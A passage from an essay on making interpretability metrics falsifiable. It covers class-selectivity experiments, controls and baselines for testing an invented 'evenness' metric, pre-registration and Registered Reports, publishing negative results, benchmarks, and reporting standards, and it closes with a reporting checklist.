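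They illustrate the first recommendation with four versions of one idea, that networks depend on units that respond to particular features, such as curves.

| Version | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective units are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective units | Such units could exist without mattering |
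| Average | If the best accuracy requires selectivity, switching off selective units should lower accuracy | Names an experiment and a result that would refute the claim |
| Strong | Switching off curve units should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the units' selectivity. If combinations of units matter more, removing a curve-selective combination should do more damage | Also predicts the size of the effect and tests a rival explanation |

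Both experiments in the strong version remove something, so they test only whether the trained network needs it, not whether it is sufficient. Leavitt and Morcos say that the strong version separates necessity from sufficiency, although they make this same point about sufficiency elsewhere in the paper.

Lee and colleagues add two standards. Claims should be reproducible, so that repeated runs and altered inputs point to the same mechanism, and predictive, so that researchers can use them to predict what a network will do in new conditions. They rate four families of method, including concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as visible signs of disease in an X-ray, and then base their answers on those concepts.

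| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements, and Lee and colleagues give far more reasons for the rating of sparse autoencoders than for the rating of probes. It's also odd to call a whole method falsifiable, since the same method can support claims that are easy to refute and claims that aren't. For example, a researcher could claim that "this probe will have an AUROC of at least 0.8 on new topics", which is easy to refute, or that "this probe reveals what the model believes", which is hard to refute unless the researcher says what else should be true if the claim is.

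More data of the same kind may not help determine what a neuron represents. Suppose a neuron is active when a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Both readings fit every example, so only a new case, such as a female doctor, could refute one of them.

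Researchers often state their goals too vaguely for a test to show that a metric is wrong. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing new methods, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them, so these percentages are approximate.

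### The case of class selectivity

Class selectivity shows how a series of tests can narrow a claim. It measures how strongly a unit prefers one class of input:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ₂ is its average for all the others. If a unit averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else, its selectivity is 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

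Selective units are easy to describe, but they are not necessarily the units a network depends on most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by switching off one unit at a time and measuring the damage to the network's performance. The Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for a network trained on MNIST and −0.428 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

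Selectivity was therefore a poor guide to how important a single unit was in these networks. But switching off one unit may do little harm if several others carry the same information. The experiment also can't show whether the networks needed selective units while they were learning.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised the units' average selectivity. If networks need selectivity, the penalty should lower accuracy. If selectivity is harmful, the penalty should raise accuracy, and if it is irrelevant, accuracy should stay the same.

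In a ResNet18 trained on small photographs, penalizing selectivity cut its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Cutting selectivity to 0.12 left accuracy about the same as without the penalty, and cutting it below 0.10 lowered accuracy increasingly. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting. In a second network, a twentyfold cut in selectivity lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

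The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations they could find, and these became less selective too.

These results refute the claim that image networks need their usual level of class selectivity. They are weaker evidence that selectivity is harmful, because many penalties improve accuracy by discouraging memorisation. An equally strong penalty on some irrelevant property would have been a useful control.

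*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) later found that selectivity in the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and then fell. Strongly penalizing selectivity in these layers from the start of training reduced accuracy, but starting the penalty after the first pass had little effect. In the last group of layers, selective units remained important throughout training.

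The claim that selectivity is unnecessary should therefore be limited to the early and middle layers after the first pass. But strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few passes also did harm, so perhaps any strong extra term in the loss disrupts early training. The same control, a penalty on an irrelevant property, would help test this.

### Stating the claim

The invented example from the previous section, that well-trained networks spread their activity evenly across units, can show how a full test would work. Suppose the researcher defines

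evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

where n is the number of units in a layer and pᵢ is one unit's share of the layer's total average activation. Four units with equal averages give an evenness of 1, while averages of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.12. The network's score is the mean over its layers.

The claim that evenness reflects good training is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, among image classifiers fully trained on ImageNet, adding evenness to the best easily computed baseline raises the R² for test accuracy by at least 0.05 in new network families. The researcher also has to fix the formula, the layers, the input images and the expected direction of the effect.

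A 95% interval for the gain that lies entirely below 0.05 would refute this claim. The threshold should depend on how large an improvement would be useful. If the baseline has an R² of 0.62, a gain of 0.05 reduces the typical prediction error by about 7%, because √(0.33 / 0.38) is 0.93. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, defends such numerical thresholds because they stop researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

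When there is no good reason to prefer one layer or formula, Mahale suggests listing every defensible analysis beforehand and requiring a minimum share of them to agree, so that nobody has to decide which one is correct. With a minimum of 95%, Mahale's own study of GPT-2 small would support neither early nor late layers, since its analyses split almost evenly between them.

### Checking the test itself

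As a null control, the researcher could shuffle the evenness scores among the networks, which should reduce the gain to about zero. The researcher should also compute evenness before training, as in the random-network controls for sparse autoencoders. If the untrained scores predict final accuracy as well as the trained scores do, the metric measures the network's design and not how well it has trained.

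A positive control should produce an effect of known size. One option is an artificial metric made from the true accuracies plus random noise, with the noise set so that the metric adds exactly 0.10 to R². If the analysis often misses this gain, the study is too small to provide much evidence about evenness.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a positive control that exposed a bad test. The test measured how much of a direction in a language model's activations lay within a set of three directions related to morality. A low score for the direction linked to refusing a request would suggest that refusal and moral content were separate. But the positive controls, which were known moral directions, scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.56).

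The test couldn't distinguish a moral direction from a random one, so a low score for refusal would have been uninformative. Because the activations at that point in the prompt varied in only about 15 effective directions, a typical random direction would score about √(3/15), or 0.45. In a space with 4,096 equally used directions, it would score about 0.03, and a moral direction would stand out.

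Null controls can fail too. In another model, a single dimension held 59% of the variance in the activations, so nearly all the random directions pointed the same way and their 95th percentile was 0.92, which almost nothing could have beaten. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling the dimensions first. This advice comes from one research programme on four models, and each problem appeared in only one or two of them.

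### Better baselines and new families

The baseline for evenness should include every easily obtained quantity that the metric's users would know, such as the logarithm of the parameter count, the depth, the number of training steps and the final training loss. Leaving out one of these can reverse the test's result.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* demonstrates this by testing an artificial brain network for a core of regions that need little stimulation to activate. This feature has an effect of 0.30 (interval 0.14 to 0.40) when compared against random networks that match only the number of connections at each region, but 0.02 (interval −0.11 to 0.15) when the random networks also match the known clusters of regions. The article estimates that 56% of the network-neuroscience studies it evaluated made at least one comparison that left out relevant existing knowledge.

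The researcher should then fit the regression on some families of networks, such as ResNets and VGG networks, and test it on others, such as vision transformers. A random split would make the test too easy, because each test network would closely resemble some of those in the fitting data. Testing on new families also checks whether the effect keeps the same direction, which it did not for the indicators of plasticity loss.

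The interval has to reflect the number of families. If 200 test networks come from only four families, they provide little evidence of how well evenness would work in a fifth. One solution is to resample whole families when calculating the interval, although four would still be too few for a reliable result.

### Changing the metric, then the behaviour

The remaining tests intervene on the network. The researcher can change evenness without changing behaviour by using the rescaling described earlier. If four ReLU units each have an average activation of 1, rescaling one tenfold changes the averages to 10, 1, 1 and 1, and evenness falls from 1 to 0.57.

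Evenness as defined, like ordinary sharpness, therefore can't be what makes a network perform well, though it might still predict accuracy. The researcher could fix the formula by adjusting each unit's activation for its outgoing weights, but that would be a new metric that needs its own test.

CKA is a popular measure of how similarly two networks represent the same data. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment that started with two identical sets of activations and moved a single data point in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate.

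The opposite test changes behaviour and checks whether the metric changes too. To test evenness this way, a researcher could train copies of a network with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels wrong, which should steadily lower test accuracy. If evenness is the same in every copy, it can't warn of this kind of failure. The layer resets used to test alpha took the same approach, though they had problems of their own.

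In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used both kinds of test on measures like CKA. They removed the least important directions from the activations in BERT's last layer until each measure showed a bigger difference than it normally does between two networks with different random starting weights. CKA reached that point only after they had removed 97% of the directions. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older and often neglected measure, reached it when accuracy was still 70%.

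A third measure, PWCCA, reacted sooner, when accuracy was 75%, but it also reacted to differences that seemed unimportant. It rated the seventh layers of two networks that differed only in random seed as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. But the seed can affect how a network performs on unusual data, so researchers should measure behaviour in such tests rather than assume it is unchanged.

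The table shows which of the four claims from the first section each test can refute.

| Test | Result that counts against the metric | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Null and positive controls | Shuffled or untrained scores do as well as the real ones | All four, since the controls show whether the other results mean anything |
| New families | Predictions fail or the effect changes direction | Prediction on new models |
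| Best cheap baseline | The gain is below the threshold | Improvement on a baseline |
| Change the metric, hold behaviour fixed | The metric moves a lot and behaviour doesn't | Causation |
| Change behaviour | The metric doesn't follow | Correlation, and prediction when such changes occur |

Passing the last test wouldn't establish causation. Wrong labels could lower both accuracy and evenness even if neither affects the other. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe this kind of association in causal language. They also warn that several explanations may remain possible even after an intervention.

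### Reading the result

Suppose that in the new families, the baseline has an R² of 0.62 and adding evenness raises it to 0.63, with a 95% interval for the gain of −0.02 to 0.04. The whole interval is below the required 0.05, so the test refutes the claim, provided that the controls worked. The best estimate is that evenness shrinks the typical prediction error by about 1%, less than the 7% the researcher had decided would be worthwhile.

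The test doesn't show that evenness adds nothing, since a gain of 0.04 is still plausible. It also doesn't refute the claim that evenness correlates with accuracy, and it provides little evidence about causation. If larger networks were more accurate because their activity was more even, evenness would be a cause of accuracy but might add nothing to a baseline that included size.

If the interval had run from −0.02 to 0.10, the result would have been inconclusive, because the true gain could be zero or twice the required amount. This interval is twice as wide as the original, and halving its width would take about four times as many independent test cases.

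| 95% interval for the gain | Verdict on a claimed gain of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.04 | Refuted |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Refuted, although the gain is probably real |
| −0.02 to 0.10 | Inconclusive |
| 0.06 to 0.10 | Supported |

Researchers often treat an inconclusive result as a refutation. The brain-network article suggests that the core of easily activated regions is redundant, because the core's estimated effect, 0.02, was not significant. But the interval around that estimate reached 0.15, half the size of the effect against the weaker comparison, and the article did not specify the smallest effect that would matter. The result is therefore consistent with redundancy but does not establish it.

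After a refutation, the researcher may notice that leaving out the first layer would have raised the gain to 0.06. That is a reasonable idea for another study, but that study would need different families, because the idea came partly from the results on these.

### Objections

A metric can be a useful diagnostic without causing anything, so someone who uses evenness only as a warning sign can ignore its failure in the rescaling test. But the failure matters once engineers start training networks to have high evenness, because a network could then raise its score by rescaling its units, without becoming more accurate.

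The best baseline may also be unavailable when people use the metric. Morcos and colleagues proposed a metric for cases where labelled data are too scarce to set some aside for testing. They switched off more and more units and measured how quickly accuracy fell, because they expected networks that memorise to depend more on single units. Across 192 networks, this measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Using it to choose among 48 combinations of training settings gave one of the five best 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice.

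This metric is meant to work without a held-out test set, so it should be judged against the information the user still has, not dismissed because a test set works better. The networks differed in learning rate and batch size, and anyone tuning them would know both, along with the training loss. The high correlation doesn't show whether the metric improves on these. A comparison with a held-out test set would still be useful to show how much accuracy the user gives up.

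Researchers need freedom to develop a new idea before they put it through such a demanding test. Leavitt and Morcos agree that research should start from intuition, and while exploring, researchers can try as many versions of evenness as they like. The protocol applies once someone claims that the metric works, and it requires networks that they didn't use while exploring.

A stronger form of this objection is that useful deep learning methods often came before the theory that explained them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in its improving predictions on shared benchmarks, whereas explainability research has no comparable measure. This lack of a measure is a good reason to test metrics against behaviour early, even with a small and imperfect test, but it doesn't justify demanding a complete theory first.

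Finally, a metric may fail a test because some other assumption was wrong, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. Every test of evenness also assumes that the input images were suitable, the accuracy figures were correct and the regression had the right form. The tests of class selectivity ran into this problem repeatedly. Those that switched off single units assumed that no other units carried the same information, and those that penalized selectivity assumed that networks couldn't move it into combinations of units.

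Positive controls help because they depend on many of the same assumptions as the test of evenness. If the analysis detects an artificial metric with a known gain, the regression and the accuracy figures are probably adequate, and the fault is more likely to lie with evenness. But the artificial metric doesn't use the input images, so the images could still be at fault. A researcher who blames them should say which images would work better and repeat the test on new families with the same threshold. If evenness fails again and the researcher blames the new images too, no result could refute the claim any longer.

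## Which reporting practices would correct the record?

A test of a metric can correct the record only if researchers publish the result when the metric fails. The best-supported practice is for journals to accept a study before its results exist. In psychology, papers accepted this way report far fewer positive findings than ordinary papers, while studies that only registered a plan report about as many as ordinary papers. Shared benchmarks and reporting standards address other faults, such as hand-picked tests and missing details. Machine-learning researchers have tried versions of all these practices, but mostly on a small scale and without a comparison group.

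### Registering a plan

Researchers pre-register a study by filing a dated record of the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before they see the results. They can still try other analyses, but readers can see which one the researchers planned.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts pre-registration for studies that test predictions on held-out data, using a two-part form. Before training any models, researchers record the question, outcome, predictors, data, measure of success and baselines. After choosing a final model but before opening the test data, they record the model's settings, any changes of plan and whether anyone has already used the test data.

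Researchers predicted with close to 100% accuracy whether a social media post would be shared at least 10 times, largely because few posts are. When they used the same data to predict the number of shares, they explained only about 35% of the variance. Someone who tried both could publish only the first result.

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one. Five of the six saw clear value in the procedure. But when the researchers asked what they would do if test accuracy was disappointing, three of the six described steps that would reuse the test data. Those three evidently hadn't learned from filling in the form why the test data should be used only once.

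A larger comparison found no sign that registering a plan reduces the share of positive results. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. On average, 69% of results were positive in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. The median sample was 216 in the pre-registered studies and 116 in the others. Researchers calculated in advance how large a sample they needed in 55% of the pre-registered studies and 23% of the others.

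Pre-registration could still affect how often studies report positive results. Converted to percentages, the 99% interval would allow a positive share from about 55% to 79% in the pre-registered studies. The researchers also chose whether to pre-register, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

Pre-registration seems to add only a modest burden. Journals took about as long to review the pre-registered studies as the others (258 days against 269). Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said that pre-registration can add stress and lengthen projects, but recommended it overall.

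Filing a plan can take very little work. For *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the researchers put a short text file in a public code repository before each pilot experiment. They also catalogued every idea they tried, including the ones they abandoned. The catalogue matters because a plan alone doesn't prevent selective reporting. Someone could register 20 plans and publish one. An outside archive is safer than a repository, where authors can alter the dates on their own files.

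When researchers register a plan in advance, they can report where they departed from it. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) registered a plan to look at no results until all sixty training runs had finished. But the software evaluated each run as it ended, so the researchers saw outcomes before they corrected an error in a supporting file and reached their verdict. They disclosed this, which lets readers allow for it.

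Studies of internal metrics are hard to preregister convincingly. Psychologists usually file their plans before their data exist, but anyone can compute a metric on a public network before filing a plan. The most convincing plan would fix the formula and test it on networks that other people release later.

### Accepting papers before the results exist

A Registered Report goes further, because reviewers judge the question and methods before the researchers collect data. This addresses both flexible analysis and the tendency to leave null results unpublished.

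Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, made the comparison described earlier, in which 96% of standard psychology papers and 44% of Registered Reports had positive results. Researchers chose which studies to submit as Registered Reports, so this was not a randomised trial, although Lee calls it a controlled test. They may have used the format for riskier ideas, or to recheck findings they already doubted. The two groups weren't matched by topic either. Scheel and colleagues searched for standard papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis" and drew a random sample.

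The rate of positive results also depends on how they are counted. Scheel and colleagues considered only the first hypothesis in each paper and counted partial support as positive. Van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every result and found a much lower rate in ordinary papers.

Unwritten negative results alone probably can't explain the gap. Suppose 44 of every 100 studies give a positive result. For 96% of published studies to be positive, 54 of the 56 negative ones would have to go unpublished. In the social-science study described earlier, researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of null results. If the same share of the negative studies went unpublished here, only about 70% of published studies would be positive. The rest of the gap would have to come from other causes, such as rejection by journals, flexible analysis or safer hypotheses in standard papers.

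Parapsychology offers an unusual check, because most scientists doubt that its effects exist. If the effects don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports* examines a parapsychology journal that used an early version of the format. In registered papers, 8.4% of 131 tests were significant (interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in the journal's other papers. The rate in registered papers is close to what chance alone would produce. Researchers chose whether to use the format here as well, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one in psychology.

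*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 standard papers. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour. They found no difference in novelty or creativity, although some researchers worry that the format favours dull work.

### Trials in machine learning

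Machine-learning researchers tried pre-registration at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) asked authors to submit a protocol without experimental results. Reviewers judged the argument and the design, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance.

*NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021) is a proceedings volume of 23 papers. In six of the abstracts, the authors report that their idea failed or the results were inconclusive. One group expected three features of the cerebellum to make a simulated network harder to fool, but found no significant improvement. Another built a partly quantum system to play two Atari games and got no meaningful results. Several other abstracts give no outcome, so there may have been more failures.

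Six out of 23 is a much higher share than in the research on fluids, where four of 82 papers reported doing worse than the standard method. But the workshop had no comparison group, and its authors had volunteered for a format that rewards careful design over good results. The trial shows that machine-learning researchers will publish failures when reviewers have already accepted the paper, but not how many of those failures would otherwise have stayed unpublished.

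In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the first workshop a successful pilot and repeated it in 2021. Pre-registration hasn't spread far since. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams wrote in 2025 that such initiatives drew few submissions compared with the main conferences, and that AI venues didn't require it.

*Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting on search and recommendation systems, recommends a publication track in which reviewers judge papers without seeing the results. It warns that authors might send their failed experiments to this track and their successes elsewhere, so the track should start as a prestigious part of an established conference.

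An extra round of review before any experiment also causes a serious delay in a field where new models appear every few weeks. As a smaller step, reviewers could ask how many configurations the authors tested, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends. Authors could answer in a sentence, although reviewers would have to trust the answer.

### Publishing failures

Researchers often drop a method that doesn't beat the best existing one because they expect reviewers to reject it, as *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* points out. Some venues now invite negative results. The MLSys workshop *Journal of Opportunities, Unexpected limitations, Retrospectives, Negative results, and Experiences* began because its organisers saw such results being "quietly shelved". The debunking challenge at NeurIPS had a similar purpose. There is little evidence on how much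 either has changed what researchers publish.

Informal notes are faster to publish than papers. Google DeepMind's team posted its negative results on sparse autoencoders on a forum, which started a useful public argument. But that team was already well known, and a student's note about a failed metric would probably attract less attention. Notes also vary in how fully they describe their methods.

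Some failures don't deserve a paper. Lee distinguishes sound experiments with negative results from experiments with flawed methods, and from cases where nobody can tell which it was. Lee also warns that a large number of low-effort reports could be worse than the current lack of reporting.

As with the test of evenness, a null result is informative only if its confidence interval is narrow. A correlation of zero has a 95% interval of −0.44 to 0.44 across 20 networks and −0.14 to 0.14 across 200.

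### The limit on arXiv submissions

Publishing more failures would add papers to an already overloaded system. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the server where many machine-learning papers first appear, announced a limit of two new papers a month per submitter. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while the server improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because AI tools speed up research and writing. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support requests.

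Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, and that rejected submissions count towards a researcher's limit. Small null findings seem especially likely to go unreported. A researcher with three papers ready but only two submissions allowed will hold back the least rewarding one, which is likely to be the null result. A short note would also count towards the limit even if moderators rejected it.

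The limit of 24 papers a year will rarely stop anyone from publishing a null result about an internal metric, because most people write fewer than that. The blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns submitting.

The limit hasn't obviously slowed submissions either. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Average growth over the previous two years was about 3% a month. One month is too short to judge the effect, and submissions might have risen faster without the limit.

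Combining small failures in one paper avoids most of the conflict between publishing null findings and staying within the limit, provided that reviewers and employers give credit for such collections. Kendiukhov reported on 141 hypotheses in a single paper, which would use one place under the limit. A combined paper is also more informative than separate notes because readers can see how many ideas failed for each one that worked.

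### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark fixes the models, data and scoring in advance, so researchers can't choose the test on which their metric looks best. NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero did this for metrics that score untrained networks.

The NeurIPS 2020 competition Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning tested metrics on trained image classifiers, including those that Martin and Mahoney later analysed. Contestants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number. The organisers ran the code on groups of networks that the contestants hadn't seen. They scored how much information the number added about the generalisation gap once the training settings were known, so a metric couldn't win just by tracking depth.

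The winning entry, by Natekar and Sharma, combined a measure of how tightly each class clusters in the activations with the network's accuracy on blends of training images. The accuracy measure uses only the network's outputs, so the result is only partly a success for internal metrics.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight kinds of test to more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Better scores on the usual metrics, such as reconstruction, didn't reliably lead to better results on practical tests. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, scored slightly worse on the usual metrics but separated concepts much better. But the benchmark's tests include automated interpretability and sparse probing, and Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random parts can nearly match trained ones on such tests. Tests fixed in advance can still be poor, so a benchmark should include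 randomised entries as null controls.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), covers four tasks and five language models. One track compares methods for finding the connections a model needs for a task, and the other compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. On the second track, SAE features did no better than the model's neurons, and a method trained with knowledge of the variable did best.

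People can overfit a benchmark by submitting many versions of a metric and keeping the best score. Organisers can reduce this by hiding the final test networks, limiting the number of entries and publishing every score. Publishing every score would also have exposed the private model versions that companies tested on Chatbot Arena.

A benchmark can also have faults that affect every entry, such as false answers that can be spotted from their wording. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues argue in *Rigor in AI* (2025) that common ideas of rigour in AI may not require proof that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Benchmarks are expensive to build, and success on one can become a goal in itself.

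### Reporting standards

Reporting standards list the details that readers need to judge a study. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning to reach scientific conclusions. It covers the study's goals, code, data, modelling, uncertainty and limitations, and has a section on leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during development. Authors reporting an internal metric would need to explain, for example, why no training run has checkpoints in both the fitting data and the test data.

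*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Under the standard, companies should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and report the number of test runs, the uncertainty and a human baseline or other comparison. They should also state what evidence would have falsified their conclusions and whether they pre-registered those conditions.

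The requirement to state what would falsify a conclusion would work well for internal metrics. A company that cites an internal detector as evidence that a model is honest could state the AUROC below which it would have withdrawn the claim.

Both standards rest mainly on expert judgement, and neither guarantees a good study. McCaslin and colleagues say theirs covers the quality of reporting and not the quality of the tests, so a company could meet every criterion and still use a poor test. Some details may also be dangerous to publish, and they suggest giving these to an independent body that can vouch for them.

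The bigger problem is adoption. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. The typical benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete by the paper's standard. These figures depend on what its software could collect, so some missing details may exist elsewhere.

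Reuel and colleagues blame part of this on the effort of filling in forms, which often repeats work teams have already done. Their tool collects the details automatically from existing records. That works for settings and scores, but no software can recover a failed variant that researchers never recorded.

### A checklist for a new metric

A paper that proposes an internal metric could cover the most important points in about a page. The examples use the invented evenness metric.

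| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim, the result that would refute it, and the date of any registered plan | "Evenness adds at least 0.05 to R². An interval entirely below 0.05 would refute this. We registered the plan before computing evenness on the test networks." |
| Every variant tried, with its result | "We tried four formulas on ten layers. The appendix gives all 40 results." |
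| The best cheap baseline, and the gain over it with an interval | "The baseline uses parameter count, depth, training steps and final training loss." |
| Null and positive controls | "We repeated the analysis with shuffled scores, untrained networks and an artificial metric with a known gain." |
| The number of independent networks and families, and everything left out | "We tested 200 networks from 12 new families and excluded three networks with damaged files." |
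| Failures, including reversals and abandoned experiments | "Evenness fell as accuracy rose in two families. We abandoned a version for language models." |
| Code, and the metric's value for every network | "Anyone can rerun the analysis or add another baseline." |
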